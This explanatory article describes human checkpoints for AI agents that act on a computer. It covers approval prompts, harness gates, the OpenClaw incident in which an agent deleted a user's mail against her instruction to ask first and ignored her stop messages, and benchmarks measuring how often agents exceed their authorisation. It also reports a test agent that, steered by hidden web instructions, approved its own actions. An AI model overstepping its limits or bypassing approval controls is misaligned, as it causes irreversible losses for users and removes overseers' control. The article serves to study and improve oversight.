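# Human checkpoints for AI agents that act on a user's computer

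## How an agent acts on a computer and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, having other software carry it out, and reading the result. Two widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, began as programmers' tools and can run on the user's own computer, where they read and edit files and run commands. Others operate a browser or a whole desktop with a pointer and keyboard, as a person does. An agent can therefore delete a file or send a private document to a stranger by mistake, where a chatbot would only write something wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that all of them give the user some part in keeping the agent safe, through approvals, limits on what the agent can reach, or written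 rules.

A checkpoint is any point in a run where a person reviews, or could review, the agent's work before the work continues. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a point where execution pauses until a person gives permission, a clarification or some other input. The wider sense is more useful here because it includes stop buttons, which let a person intervene but don't pause the run until someone presses them.

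### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the Clients folder, which holds 140 documents, and email Priya a summary of its contents. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* divides the process that follows into five steps, and Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes much the same cycle at OpenAI.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a list of the functions it may call.
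2. The model produces output. On the first round this is probably a function call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments: `list_files`, with the folder "Clients".
3. The harness executes the call. It can also hold the call, change it or refuse it.
4. The harness adds the result, here 140 file names, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next call.
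5. When the model produces a message with no function call in it, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

The calls in between might open some documents, create subfolders, move files, delete apparent duplicates and send the email. A real call is hardly more complex than the invented one above. In Bolin's example, the function is `shell`, and its arguments are a command that displays a text file and the directory to run it in. The harness returns the file's contents with the same identifying number as the call.

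The model acts on the computer only through the harness, so the harness is where a check can be enforced. An instruction such as "Ask me before deleting anything" is only more text to the model, and in one incident an agent deleted its user's email despite an instruction to ask first. There is also no full list of calls at the start, since the model picks each one after receiving the last result. Wang and colleagues argue that a user cannot specify every permission in advance because new sub-goals turn up while the agent works. Bolin mentions that a run could involve hundreds of calls before control returns to the user.

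### Named functions and clicks on a screen

In the folder example, each call has a readable name. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) regard such calls as the most legible way for an agent to act, because the receiving service can check the arguments and record the request. They add that a valid argument can still be wrong. For example, a `send_email` call with a well-formed address for the wrong Priya passes every format check.

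Many programs offer no such functions. An agent can then work from screenshots: the harness sends a picture of the screen, the model returns clicks and keystrokes, and the harness performs them and sends a new picture. In Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, a click is a pair of coordinates, such as 512 across and 742 down. A reviewer needs to know whether a Send button is at that position and will still be there a moment later, which the coordinates don't show. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a small error in the coordinates makes the agent click on something else, and that a short delay between check and action can do the same. One of OpenAI's sample programs therefore checks the position again immediately before it clicks. Google's newer models explain the purpose of each proposed action, which helps a reviewer, though the explanation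 comes from the same model as the click.

A model working from screenshots may also return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and another click. Because one reply can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to ask before each action. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short scripts that operate the interface, so one call can contain loops and conditions. On the folder task, one script could move all 140 files, and a person who approves the script approves every move. Chen and colleagues write that commands and scripts are often easier to log than clicks, but that each mistake in one can do more harm.

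### Eight places to step in

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) groups the common arrangements into three types: a person approves an action beforehand, a person reviews it afterwards, or the agent runs unattended and stops at a risk signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. It treats this choice as a harness setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. A finer breakdown of the folder task gives eight places where a person can step in.

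| Checkpoint | What the person sees | What they can still change | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | The intended steps: sort by year, remove duplicates, email Priya | Everything | Some reading before work starts |
| Approval of every action | Each call and its arguments, one at a time | That call and whatever follows | An interruption for every call |
| Approval of risky actions only | The deletions and the email, but not the moves | The held calls and whatever follows | A few interruptions, and trust in the sorting of risky from safe |
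| Scheduled pause | The work so far, say after every 40 files | The remaining files, and earlier moves | An interruption even when nothing is wrong |
| Question from the agent | One question, often with options | The choice in question | A short answer |
| Live watching with a stop button | Each step as it happens | Whatever has not yet run | Attention for the whole run |
| Final check | The tidied folder, the sent summary, the closing message | Only what is reversible | One review, longer if something is wrong |
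| Undo | The damage, once somebody notices it | Changes for which a saved copy exists | Time to restore, and perhaps the loss of good work done since |

Wang and colleagues found approval prompts, where the harness holds one action until the person allows or refuses it, in 15 of the 21 products in April 2026. They also describe the burden of these prompts, with a single request to reorganise some code setting off dozens. Asking only about risky actions would reduce that burden, but it is difficult to decide what counts as risky. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, lists which actions need confirmation and when. Deleting data and sending messages always need it at the moment of action, whereas moving or renaming files can go ahead if the user's opening request plainly allowed it. OpenAI also advises that the agent do as much safe work as it can before stopping to ask, just before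 the action that creates the risk. The user with the untidy folder would therefore see no prompt for the moves, one or more for the deletions and one for the email. Google instead has a safety system label each proposed action as allowed, in need of confirmation, or blocked.

Software can also replace the person entirely. Wang and colleagues wrote in April that no deployed product trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Practice has since moved some way from that. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, recent versions of the product start by default in a mode where a classifier, an automatic sorting program, reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The user can still switch to a manual mode that prompts them before file edits and commands, or to a mode where the agent only explores and proposes a plan.

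A scheduled pause comes at a fixed interval, whatever the agent is doing. Anthropic lets developers set a crude version of this, a limit on the number of rounds in a run, after which the loop stops. A question from the agent takes less effort from the user and is more relevant, but the agent asks only when the model treats something as unclear, so an agent that has confidently misread a file name will not ask about it.

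Watching an agent live seems to be the most complete form of supervision, but it requires sustained attention. In Claude Code, the user can press the escape key to cancel the running call at once, or type a correction, which the model reads when the calls in progress have finished. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and interviewed them afterwards. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control, and one said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a Codex run that lasted 25 hours, which is too long for a user to watch in full.

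Undo may not work for the folder task. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it and can restore the copy later. Anthropic warns that this does not cover files changed by shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to move and delete files. An agent may well use these commands to tidy a folder. Restoring the saved copies also can't reverse actions on remote systems, such as sending the email to Priya.

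### What each position can reveal

Suppose the agent's plan includes the step "remove duplicate files", and the user approves it. Forty calls later, the agent mistakes `lease_v2.pdf` and `lease_final.pdf` for copies of the same document and calls `delete_file` on the first, which is the only signed version. The user could not have caught this mistake when reviewing the plan, because the agent chose which file to delete during the run. Similarly, if the plan mentions Priya only by first name, the user cannot tell from it that the agent will later choose the wrong Priya.

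An approval prompt would show the user both arguments. The email address might well look wrong at a glance, but the file name would look fine, and the user would have to open both leases to discover the problem. A prompt with two buttons does little to encourage that. At the final check, the folder looks neat and nothing shows that a file is missing.

Approval prompts can also miss errors that show only across several actions. If the user wanted the documents sorted by client and the agent is sorting them by year, each move looks harmless on its own, but a plan review would show the mistake in one line. Zhu and Cai similarly point out that a series of calls, each of them permitted, can add up to a result that nobody would have permitted. Adding checkpoints of one kind therefore does not make up for the lack of another, because even a diligent reviewer can catch only the errors visible at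 that checkpoint.

At a checkpoint, a person can review, override or refine what the agent is doing. Reviewing means reading the plan, the call or the result, which doesn't by itself change the next action. Overriding means stopping the agent from taking the next action, by refusing it, ending the run or taking over the mouse. Refining means changing the plan, the arguments or the instructions so that the agent continues with a different next action. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a tool built around refinement, in which the user edits the plan or the draft email directly before the agent continues. In the folder task, the user would correct Priya's address in the draft and let the agent send it.

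Approval prompts can support all of this, but not if they offer only yes or no. Anthropic lists the replies developers can offer: approve, approve with changed arguments, reject with a reason, suggest an alternative, or send a new instruction. A rejection reaches the model as the result of its call, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An override at a prompt therefore blocks one call but does not necessarily stop the agent from pursuing the same goal. An agent denied permission to delete the lease, for example, could move it to the trash instead. The list also includes "approve and remember", after which matching calls skip the prompt. A user who picks it to save time gives up later checkpoints, perhaps without realizing it.

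Human checkpoints assume that the person is paying attention. Research on people who supervise machines gave two reasons to doubt this before language models existed: habituation and automation complacency. Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt as it is repeated, as happens with alarms and security warnings. Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts to the browser warnings that people click through unread. Automation complacency means that people check a machine less closely because it has usually been right. The term comes from aviation, where it described crews who stopped cross-checking an autopilot that had given them no trouble. Fewer prompts should reduce habituation, but they do little for complacency. A more reliable agent may well make complacency worse, since a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty runs has little reason to look hard at the next.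 Zhu and Cai add that people may approve a recommendation simply because the agent framed it confidently.

### The case for waiting until the end

A user might reasonably decide that the intermediate checkpoints are not worth the trouble and review only the finished work. This final check interrupts the user once, and it is the only one that shows the whole result, including whether the files in the folder fit together and whether the summary matches them. Programmers often work this way, with good reason. Zhu and Cai note that version control shows what the agent changed, tests can run on the result, and a failed change can often be reversed. Where those supports exist, a user who waits until the end loses little beyond the agent's time.

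The folder task has fewer of them. By the time the user looks, the agent has sent the email, and the lease may be gone too if the agent deleted it permanently. These actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects without unreasonable effort or expense. A final check can find such an error but not prevent it, which is why OpenAI puts its confirmations immediately before deletion and sending.

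Even reversible errors can create a lot of work, because the agent builds on them. If it matches "LH" to the wrong client at the tenth document, it will file the next thirty on that basis and repeat the mistake in the summary. Zhou and colleagues observe that a single early error can force the user to redo the whole task, and the chance that a run contains at least one error grows with its length. A one-minute check by the user after forty files would have kept the mistake out of the other hundred.

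The hardest errors to catch in a final check are those that leave the result looking right. The agent's closing message doesn't show whether the work is sound, because the loop ends when the model writes one either way. OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome as well. In one of its samples, the agent opens a panel to read a parcel's pickup code, and the program inspects the page itself before reporting success. That works when someone can define success beforehand, but no such test exists for whether two leases were duplicates. A person has to open both, if both still exist. Only experiments can measure the catch rate, the share of wrong results that reviewers detect.

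## The deleted inbox: an instruction to ask first that did not hold

Summer Yue directs alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025, to sort old email. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp, and is most useful when it has access to the user's whole digital life. Yue ran it on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and sent it messages from her phone.

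Yue had tried the arrangement for some weeks on what she called a toy inbox, and it had worked well, so she turned to her real one. According to her posts on X, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on 23 February, she told the agent to check this inbox as well and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". She was asking for a plan review, but the agent deleted mail without waiting for her.

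### The stop messages

Yue also posted a screenshot of the chat. According to Willison's description of it, she asked what was going on at 6:00 in the evening, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the chat was filling with commands the agent was running on the Mac mini. One included the note "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep. Another read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb", and the agent stopped only when she killed the processes by hand.

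Accounts of the damage differ. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the agent's report to Yue that it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails. "Hundreds" is probably the best figure, though it comes from the agent, not from a count of the mailbox. Trashed mail can often be recovered for a while, and none of these accounts makes clear how much Yue got back.

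A final check would have come too late to prevent any of the deletions. The agent was supposed to produce a list of suggestions for Yue to review, but it deleted mail first. Yue was following the run on her phone and objected within a minute of asking what was happening, but she still lost mail.

The problem at this stage was therefore how chat messages work, not Yue's attention. A message is input for the model, so it can change what the agent does only after the model has received it, and only if the model then follows it. OpenClaw may have held Yue's messages until it finished the work in progress, much as Claude Code does with a typed correction, or the model may have read them and carried on. Landymore presents the agent's lines as replies to Yue, but Willison describes them as comments inside commands, like the notes programmers leave in their code. None of the quoted lines refers to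 anything she wrote, which is consistent with the model not having received her messages yet but doesn't prove it.

Yue may also have missed a working stop command. In Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters say that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they are right, the harness probably compares each incoming message with that word before the model sees it, and Yue's messages would not have matched because they all contained other words too. It is a lot to expect someone to remember the exact wording while an agent is emptying their inbox. Killing the processes worked because it shut down the harness, but Yue could do that only because she was close enough to run to the machine.

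### Context compaction

Yue says the agent skipped the approval step because it lost her instruction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Everything the agent reads stays in the conversation, so a large inbox can fill the window. According to OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), when space runs short, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and keeps the recent messages as they are, a process called compaction. OpenClaw's *Compaction* adds that this happens automatically by default, and that the full history stays on disk while the model works from the shortened version.

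According to Yue, her real inbox was "too huge" and triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost in the process. The instruction came before the agent read the mail, so it would have been in the older text by the time the window filled up. A summary could have accurately recorded that the user wanted help archiving and deleting old mail, and listed the messages to keep, but left out the instruction to ask first.

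If this is what happened, the weeks of practice could not have exposed the problem. A small inbox would not fill the context window, so those runs showed only how the agent behaved while the instruction was still in it. They also led to automation complacency in Yue, who studies AI safety for a living. In replies quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the workflow had gone well for weeks.

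Compaction is Yue's explanation, however, not an established cause. She told another user that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but that she might have missed one and had not yet worked that part out. A leftover instruction could have led the agent to act even with her condition still in its context.

According to Landymore, when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is weak evidence against compaction as the cause, because Yue's question had just put the instruction back into the conversation. The summary that OpenClaw wrote during the run could settle whether compaction dropped the instruction, but none of the press accounts quotes it.

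### A request to the model and a gate in the harness

Whichever explanation is right, the agent could delete mail without Yue's consent. Her rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and nothing in the harness enforced it. After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a memory file, which Tom's Hardware notes would survive compaction. That addresses the loss of the instruction that Yue described, but the model can still fail to follow the rule.

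A gate in the harness works whether or not the model follows the instruction to ask first. Suppose the harness has a setting that holds any command that moves mail to the trash. If the model no longer has the instruction in its context and tries to trash 200 messages, the harness holds the command and sends a prompt to Yue's phone. The mail stays in the inbox until she answers. Compaction can't remove the setting because it was never part of the conversation.

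OpenClaw already had a mechanism of this type. Its *Exec approvals* (2026), in a version from 21 February, two days before Willison's post, describes a safety interlock for commands on the user's computer. A command runs only if the general policy and a list of permitted commands allow it and, where the user has chosen to require approval, the user approves it. According to the current version, the machine executing the command enforces the check. Nothing public shows how Yue had set this up. By April, OpenClaw's documentation described running without approval prompts as the default on the host computer. The default in February may have been different, but the April default shows how a user could have approval prompts available and never see one.

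Even with the gate switched on, a permission rule can be too broad. In Yue's screenshot, the agent searches her mail with a command-line program called `gog`. A user tired of approving searches might add `gog` to the permitted list, and if the rule covers the whole program, any deletions it can perform would also run without approval. A gate also relies on people reading its prompts, which they don't always do.

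For a task that only calls for suggestions, it would be safer to give the agent read-only access to the mail. Isolating the agent, which is the usual advice, would have helped less here. Krebs on Security quotes James Wilson, a technology journalist, who won't use such agents without first putting them in something like a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the real one. This protects the files on the Mac mini, but not an inbox on a remote server if the agent holds credentials that let it delete messages there.

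### How often agents overstep

Yue's post drew close to ten million views, but one incident can't show how common the problem is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it with a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The paper opens with a milder version of Yue's experience, in which a user asks for suggestions about her work inbox and the agent archives and deletes some messages on its own. Nothing important is lost, so a test that looked only for harm would pass the agent. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the user had not authorised the deletions.

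The test has 286 tasks, based on 44 documented cases in which agents went beyond their instructions and on variations that change the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of one or more actions that the instruction does not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the unauthorised action is to post there from the user's account. The test environment allows the unauthorised actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them. A run counts as overstepping if the agent takes any action on the list.

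Zhang and colleagues ran every task in 24 configurations, which combined four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. Of the 6,864 runs, 1,315 (19.2%) contained an unauthorised action. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97.

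Agents overstepped about as often when they completed a task as when they did not. They overstepped in 19.1% of completed runs and, by the paper's counts, in 19.7% of the others. Across the 24 configurations, the completion rate and the overstepping rate also had a correlation of zero. This is weaker evidence, because 19 of the configurations completed between 93% and 97% of tasks, which leaves little variation in completion rate. A user therefore can't tell from a completed task whether the agent overstepped along the way.

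The tasks also suggest that ordinary working conditions can cause more trouble than attacks. In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressures and 17.6% under malicious instructions planted in the material. The everyday pressures include vague requests, tempting items next to the ones in scope, and permitted routes that take more steps than the forbidden shortcut. One category, which closely matches Yue's explanation, is a collection so large that the agent blurs or loses an early detail about the limits of the task.

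Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in three attempts in 24.3% of the combinations of task and configuration. If every attempt carried an independent risk of about 19%, the figure would be around 47%. The failures therefore seem to cluster in particular situations, so a long record of good behaviour in one situation, such as Yue's weeks of success, may be a poor guide to the next.

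Agents could put questions to a simulated user, who answered when contacted and refused anything unauthorised. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked something before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the others. Agents might ask more on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway, and Zhang and colleagues caution against concluding that asking prevents overstepping. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and an unauthorised action, the agent asked its first question only after the first unauthorised action. *DelegationBench* (2026), a related benchmark, found that models ask less often while acting than their own judgements about when to ask would suggest. It also points out that AuthorizationBench measures only overreach, so an agent that pestered its user about everything would score well.

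### Written limits and different harnesses

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the programming agent Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one included text setting out what the user consented to. With the GLM-4.6 model, the agent overstepped in none of the runs that had the text and in 17.1% of those without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% with the text and 15.8% without it. Written limits can therefore work quite well while the model can see them, so losing one is serious. The effect was much smaller in a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways, at 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6, so the first result probably shows the instruction at its most useful.

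The larger set had 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs across four products. In a typical task, the agent must tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. The same Sonnet 4.6 model overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. OpenHands also had the highest completion rate of the four products. The test ran with permission gates disabled, so the Claude Code figure does not apply to users who approve each command. The automatic scoring also overcounted somewhat. In a sample of 50 runs, it found every case that a human reviewer marked as overeager, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

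These results are hard to reconcile with AuthorizationBench, where OpenHands averaged 18.1% and Anthropic's harness 19.6%. The two benchmarks used different tasks, models and software versions, which could each have contributed to the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues also gave every harness the same tools and deliberately left the forbidden actions open, which may have removed whatever restrained OpenHands in the other study. If so, checking which actions a harness actually stops matters more than choosing one with a cautious reputation.

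None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one, but that would be true only if the tasks resembled those in the benchmark. Every benchmark task includes a pressure to overstep, and the original 44 come from cases where an agent had already done so. Qu and colleagues likewise kept only tasks with traps that a scripted reckless agent would trigger and a cautious one could avoid. *SNARE* (2026) went further and directed more of its 10,000 runs towards the scenarios that most often caused trouble. Its result of 19.5% is close to the AuthorizationBench figure only by coincidence.

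Most everyday requests probably contain less temptation, which would make the true rate lower. But AuthorizationBench counts only the unauthorised actions on its lists, and it limits runs to five minutes and 35 turns, so its results are weak evidence about the long sessions in which compaction becomes likely. Estimating the rate for ordinary use would require a random sample of real runs, with someone checking each one against what the user had asked for.

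## Magentic-UI: review before, during and after a task

Yue's arrangement had one checkpoint, which existed only as a sentence in the chat. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype that Microsoft released in May 2025, has several, most built into the software. The user types a task into one half of the window and watches the agent's browser in the other. The paper *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports tests with simulated and real users.

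A lead model called the Orchestrator writes a plan and gives each step to a specialised agent, such as one that operates the browser or one that writes code. The software lists the user as a member of the same team, so the Orchestrator can also give the user a step.

### Buying a charger

Mozannar and colleagues explain planning with the request "buy a charger for my Surface laptop". The Orchestrator might propose finding one on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's own shop sells the official charger, they can change that step. The plan is a short list in ordinary sentences. The user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, or ask for changes in the chat. The agents start work only when the user presses a button or types "accept".

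Suppose the agent then goes to the right shop but selects a charger with the wrong wattage. The user can click in the browser view, which pauses the agent and hands over control, then choose the right charger and tell the agent what has changed. The user can also take over to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle some sites use to keep out automated visitors. Card details can be entered this way too, but they do not stay private. Mozannar and colleagues warn that the system sends screenshots of the browser, including whatever the user has typed there, to the company that supplies the model.

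If the charger is out of stock, the Orchestrator can ask the user whether a substitute would do. A short text describing the user sets out when it should ask: it may ask clarifying questions, but should do its best with the other agents before asking for help. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording through informal testing because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile. Five of the 12 people who later tested Magentic-UI wanted it to ask more questions when a task was vague.

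When the agent is about to click the button that places an order, Magentic-UI holds the click and prompts the user to accept or deny it. After the purchase, it shows a final summary with any useful links, and the user can look back through the steps and screenshots or ask follow-up questions. This final review is the weakest checkpoint for a purchase, since the shop already has the money. People may also not use it well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three studies of Magentic-UI, participants missed errors when they checked its work.

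If a step proves impossible, the Orchestrator writes a new plan and needs the user's approval again. An approved plan still leaves the agents a lot of freedom. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had only two steps, so a single step can cover many clicks. They also often saw agents do more within a step than its description implied. The user who approved "buy the charger from Microsoft" has not approved a particular delivery option or an extended warranty that the agent adds at checkout.

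### How the system decides to ask

Magentic-UI calls its approval mechanism an action guard. The developers labelled each type of action as never, always or maybe irreversible. The harness carries out "never" actions, such as scrolling, at once. It asks the user before every "always" action, such as uploading a file. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether the user needs to approve.

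The judge receives the proposed action and the history of the run, and replies only YES or NO. Its instructions tell it to consider safety, privacy, how hard the action is to undo and the effects on other people. They list purchases, emails and submitted forms as examples of actions that need approval, and a harmless web search as one that doesn't. If the judge is unsure, it should answer YES.

The fixed part of this decision is reliable but crude, because a click has the same label whether it opens a menu or spends $80. The charger order therefore goes to the user for approval only if the judge recognises it as a purchase. It probably will, given the instructions, but this still depends on a model following an instruction, as it did in Yue's case. The judge has an easier job than Yue's agent had, because it answers one narrow question and the harness supplies the instructions afresh each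 time, so they can't disappear when a long conversation is compacted.

Users can avoid relying on the judge by making the guard stricter. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, users can require approval for every action, including button clicks. They can also list the websites the agent may visit freely. For any other site, the agent must ask permission and show the exact address, the page title and its reason for going there.

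The 12 testers mostly complained about unnecessary prompts. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a cart, and four specifically wanted approval for payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Two others preferred more prompts than strictly necessary, so no single setting would have suited everyone. The testers' comments don't show how often the judge let a risky action through, and Mozannar and colleagues give no error rate for it.

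Magentic-UI's developers tested the whole system against 24 attacks, including web pages with hidden instructions and fake browser updates. None succeeded with the default settings. This was partly due to the approval prompts, but Magentic-UI also runs its browser and code in containers sealed off from the user's files and logins. When a tester asked for all the system's environment variables, which can include secret keys, the agent printed them. This did no harm because the container held no sensitive keys.

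With the protections deliberately disabled, the agent followed some hidden instructions. In one case it logged into Magentic-UI's own web interface and approved its own actions, so an approval button on a web page is a safeguard only if the agent's browser can't reach it.

### The simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether human help improves results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require searching the web, reading files and running code. They gave 162 of its questions to agents controlled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Language models also simulated the users, who could comment on the plan, help when the agents got stuck, and supply an answer if the agents produced none.

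| Set-up | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | none |
| With a stronger model, o4-mini, as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With GPT-4o as the user, given a human-written plan for each question | 51.9% | 10% |

People working without an agent score about 92% on GAIA. When the agents did ask for help, they asked between one and two times per question on average. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback could improve performance considerably, at a fraction of the cost of people doing the tasks themselves.

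The largest gain is hard to interpret, however, because the human-written plans often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues instructed the simulated user not to reveal it, and report that it revealed the answer in only 6% of the tasks that the agents answered themselves. But the simulated user gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 questions, and the improvement over the agents alone was about 35 questions. In the most extreme case, these answers could account for most of the gain, leaving little to be explained by better plans or timely hints.

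Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like and not only when asked. This assumes that real people are otherwise as good as the simulated users, but they could easily do worse. A simulated user reads every plan in full and never gets bored, and this one had access to a good solution. The experiment also doesn't test whether users catch dangerous actions, since GAIA only asks for answers to questions.

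These results also come from the models of early 2025. With o4-mini controlling the agents instead of advising them, Magentic-UI answered 42.5% of GAIA's separate test questions without any help. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it suggests that upgrading the agents' model might have helped about as much as asking the better model for advice. Agents have improved a lot since. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced a system built on Magentic-UI and its predecessor with a single agent using GPT-5.4, and success on a set of web tasks rose from 67% to 83%. Better agents leave fewer failures for a user to fix, so the same help would probably add less today.

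### Rules and models as triggers

Microsoft has since replaced Magentic-UI with MagenticLite, which runs on smaller models. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* explains that MagenticLite still pauses both browser and code actions for approval at critical points, such as payments and logins. In the browser, the model that does the clicking now learns during training when to stop.

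Awadallah and colleagues built that training around three conditions: whether the user has authorised the irreversible action, given all the details of the task, and supplied the necessary personal information. If the user asks the agent to fill out a contact form, provides everything it needs and adds "Submit it", the agent should submit the form without pausing. Without that instruction, it should fill in the form and ask before submitting. An automatic check removed training examples in which the agent went past one of these points without permission.

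The previous browser model, Fara-7B, was trained never to go past a critical point. Microsoft Research relaxed this restriction after finding that it got in the way of useful tasks such as filling out forms. Awadallah and colleagues report that the new models stop at critical points about as often as the old one did. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will stop, and a user can't inspect trained behavior as they could a list of rules.

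Microsoft acknowledges this problem in the documentation for Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents. A preview feature lets an agent that operates a computer send review requests to a person. Microsoft says these requests come from "probabilistic AI model behavior", so they may not appear when someone would want a pause, and may appear when no pause is needed. It tells customers not to rely on them as a fail-safe. The agent may also ask for information it shouldn't have, so Microsoft tells reviewers not to send passwords or card numbers. Similarly, VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that the programming tool's model-based risk assessment "can make mistakes".

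An experiment in *SEAM* (2026) shows that agents can fail to act on a reason to stop that they read earlier in a task, even when asked whether to stop. The researchers recreated the exact state of each agent that had reached a final review page, let one copy continue as usual, and asked the other whether to submit or stop. Asking reduced the share of harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points across harmful tasks, and lowered completion of harmless tasks by less than 3 points. When the page showed the reason for stopping, the reduction was 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read the reason several steps earlier, in the email containing the request, asking made almost no difference.

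A separate judge like Magentic-UI's might do better because it only assesses the action. Still, the result suggests that models are least dependable when spotting a danger requires connecting information from two screens. If the user said at the start that the charger was for an older laptop, the order page might look normal even if it showed the wrong charger.

The alternative is to base the decision on rules. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, administrators of the software-development platform set each of the agent's tools to always allow, always ask or always deny. The agent can't see a denied tool, so it can't try to use it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that rules determine the outcome and that a model's assessment serve only as an extra input, because a model that reads the same untrusted material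 as the agent can be manipulated into marking a dangerous request as low-risk. Magentic-UI's judge seems vulnerable to this because the run history it reads can include text from web pages.

Rules for when an agent must pause work best when each kind of action has its own name. A rule can pause every `delete_file` call, but it can't easily tell an order button from a menu when the agent's action is just a click at a pair of coordinates. Browser agents therefore can't easily avoid relying on a model's judgement for some pauses, unless the user is prompted for every click. A sensible compromise would let the model add pauses to those the rules require, but not remove any.

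Users can also set the rules themselves. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a tool that prompts the user whenever an operation goes beyond a boundary they have already approved. Fourteen of the 16 participants said they would leave the decision to a model only for low-stakes tasks. All 16 said they would trust ConLeash over the model in cases where ConLeash would prompt the user. They had just used ConLeash, which may have made them favor it, and their trust doesn't show that it was more accurate.

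A rule requires OpenAI's Codex to pause and request approval before going beyond the limits of its sandbox, the restricted area in which it works. Users can send these requests to a separate reviewer model. If the reviewer refuses, the agent has to find a safer approach or stop and ask.

### More than yes or no

Four of Magentic-UI's 12 testers asked for an option besides accepting or refusing when an approval prompt appeared. They had been changing their plans while the agent worked. Suppose the charger order is correct except that the agent has selected express delivery. Denying the click stops the order but doesn't tell the agent what is wrong. The user can pause the agent and change the delivery option in the browser, but they have to know that this is possible and leave the prompt to do it.

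The same wish appears in *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of blind people's use of desktop agents. Participants wanted the agent to involve them in consequential steps, and the study recommends letting users approve, modify or stop an action before it takes effect. Being able to modify an action at the prompt would matter even more to these users, since taking over a browser shown as a live picture helps little if they can't see it.

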